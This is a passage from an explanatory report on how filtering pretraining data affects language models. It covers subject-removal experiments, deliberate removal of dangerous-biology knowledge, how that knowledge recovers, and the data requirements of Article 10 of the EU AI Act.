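In one part of the study, the researchers used three subjects that are rare in web text: astronomy (0.53% of the tokens), the programming language Rust (0.22%) and Chinese (0.15%). They trained 48 models of 20 million to 300 million parameters, cutting each subject to a chosen share of its normal amount that varied from model to model. They then tested each model on words that require knowledge of the subject. Because a model that has trained for longer is better at everything, they compared models with the same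 background loss (the loss on text outside the three subjects).

Filtering one subject had a large effect on that subject and almost no effect on the other two. With 3% of the normal amount of text on a subject, a model with 1 billion parameters had to lower its background loss by a further 0.62 to reach the halfway point in astronomy, 0.97 in Rust and 0.29 in Chinese. Lowering it by 0.62 means giving the correct next token nearly twice the probability, on average, across all other text. In Feldman and Zhang's deletion experiment on CIFAR-100, the damage was likewise almost entirely confined to test images that resembled the deleted ones.

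Chess allowed a cleaner test of what models can learn from the remaining data. A player in check must respond to it, and Marosi and Antal trained models only on games without checks. When these models met their first check, they ranked the human player's move above all other legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. They had learned to recognize good replies from positions without checks. But they gave only about half of their probability to legal moves, compared with 85–91% for the ordinary models, and much of the rest went to moves that ignored the check.

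Larger models did not close this kind of gap. When the researchers kept 10% of the training signal for replies to check, the delay was about the same for models with 10 million and 3 billion parameters. The deficit also grew during training. Over one stretch, the odds of a legal reply from a model with none of the signal fell fourfold relative to those of a fully trained model, while the odds for a model with 30% of the signal fell by only about a fifth. Keeping a small share of a rare kind of example therefore helps far more than its size suggests.

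General progress did help models catch up faster once the data returned. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with 3% of the normal amount of Rust predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. Marosi and Antal then continued its training on unfiltered text. The table gives the amount of text it needed to recover, both in total and as a share of what the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

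| Part of the accuracy gap closed | Tokens of ordinary text after the return | Share of the unfiltered model's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 9.4 million | 2.1% |
| Three quarters | 40 million | 3.4% |
| Nine tenths | 341 million | 13% |

Only about 21,000 of the first 9.4 million tokens were Rust. The saving is smaller after counting the 259,000 Rust tokens the filter had missed. With those included, the model reached the halfway point after reading 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model had. Its ability to write working code recovered much more slowly than its ability to predict Rust terms. When Rust was returned to the training data, 18% of the model's programs compiled, against 45% for the unfiltered model. The figure was still only 20% after 126 million tokens, and after 500 million it was 37%, against 41% for the unfiltered model. The comparison rests on a single pair of models at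 this size.

Twelve smaller models, each trained with one subject removed completely, usually reached the halfway point with 2–7.5% as many tokens on that subject as an unfiltered model needed, with no trend across model sizes. The reduction was largest when a model had already trained well past the point where it would normally have learned the skill.

These results are mildly encouraging for the groups in the audits. A dialect shares most of its words and grammar with the rest of the data, so a model probably learns much of it from other text and could pick up the rest quickly. This is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments removed a dialect. Learning the rest quickly also helps only if somebody puts the missing text back. A developer who has never checked what the filter deleted has no reason to do so, and for some dialects there may be little more text to find.

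### Removing knowledge on purpose

Some developers want a model not to know about a subject, such as how to make biological weapons. Their experiments are a second test of how far the damage from filtering spreads beyond the filtered subject, and the researchers were looking for such side effects.

For *Deep Ignorance*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford to train models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. Their filter flagged any document with two or more of about 6,000 terms typical of dangerous biology, roughly 10% of the data. A stricter version deleted every flagged document. A milder version did the same for most of the training data, but used a trained classifier to decide which flagged documents to delete from the last 50 billion tokens.

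The milder filter lowered the model's score on 1,200 questions about dangerous biology almost to the level of guessing, with no notable loss of other knowledge. The stricter one lowered that score a little further, but also slightly lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Most of the deleted tenth must have been harmless text, and removing it did little damage on most other tests. EleutherAI concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

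That conclusion suits a developer who wants to remove a danger, but broad tests are poor at detecting narrow losses. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if a filter lowered the virology score by 20 points and changed nothing else, the average over subjects would fall by 0.35 points, which is easy to miss.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of documents. Accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. At that cut-off they found no significant drop in other abilities, including ordinary chemistry and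 biology, but accuracy in those two subjects was the first to fall when the filter was too aggressive.

A filter can do very well in testing and still fail in use. The classifier that did best on artificial documents, a large model given written instructions, made results slightly worse when it was added as a second check on real pretraining text. Larson and Leach's audit of scanned pages and the work on shuffled question-and-answer pairs support a similar conclusion about label errors.

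Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how much a model loses in one subject when a neighbouring subject is filtered out of its training data. They removed medicine and tried to keep biology, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They mainly compared deleting whole documents with removing individual tokens. With token filtering, the model either skips the medical words when it learns or sees a blank marker in their place, and still learns from the rest of the page.

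At every strength tested, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering for the same damage to medical prediction. Deleting a whole document also removes the harmless sentences around a medical passage, much as C4's word list removed entire pages because of one word. When blank markers replaced the filtered tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. The largest filtered models did about as badly as guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

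The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size. Marosi and Antal found that in chess, size itself made little difference, but the gap grew as a model improved, and larger models usually improve further. A widening gap helps a developer who filters on purpose, but if a filter removes a group's text by accident, larger models could leave that group further behind other users.

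Lost knowledge returned more easily in some experiments than in others. EleutherAI trained its filtered models on 300 million tokens of papers about dangerous biology, and they still did worse than the unfiltered model. The Rust model recovered half of its lost accuracy after training on a tiny amount of Rust. One likely reason is that much of Rust is a small set of rules that recur on every page, while biology exam questions draw on thousands of separate facts. If so, restoring a filtered dialect would take fairly little training, but restoring local history or specialist medicine would take much more.

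Models can also use facts they never stored if those facts are given in the prompt. When EleutherAI put the relevant abstract before the question, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. A search tool could make up for some missing topics in the same way, provided that the text exists and the search finds it.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness, to limit errors in their data and keep it representative. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people the system is meant to be used on.

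The Article calls for data that is sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, correct, and it leaves developers to weigh one goal against the other. A detector that deletes every suspicious record could make a dataset cleaner but less representative. The Article therefore also requires developers to look for biases that could lead to discrimination and to identify gaps in the data. It lists cleaning among the steps they must manage properly.

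Checking for such gaps usually requires knowing who is in the data, so Hong and colleagues had to guess from faces. Article 10 of the EU AI Act allows providers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data such as ethnic origin when needed to detect and correct bias.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 10 does not apply to general-purpose language models as such. Their developers have a separate duty to document how they selected and filtered their training data, but the Act does not require that data to be representative.
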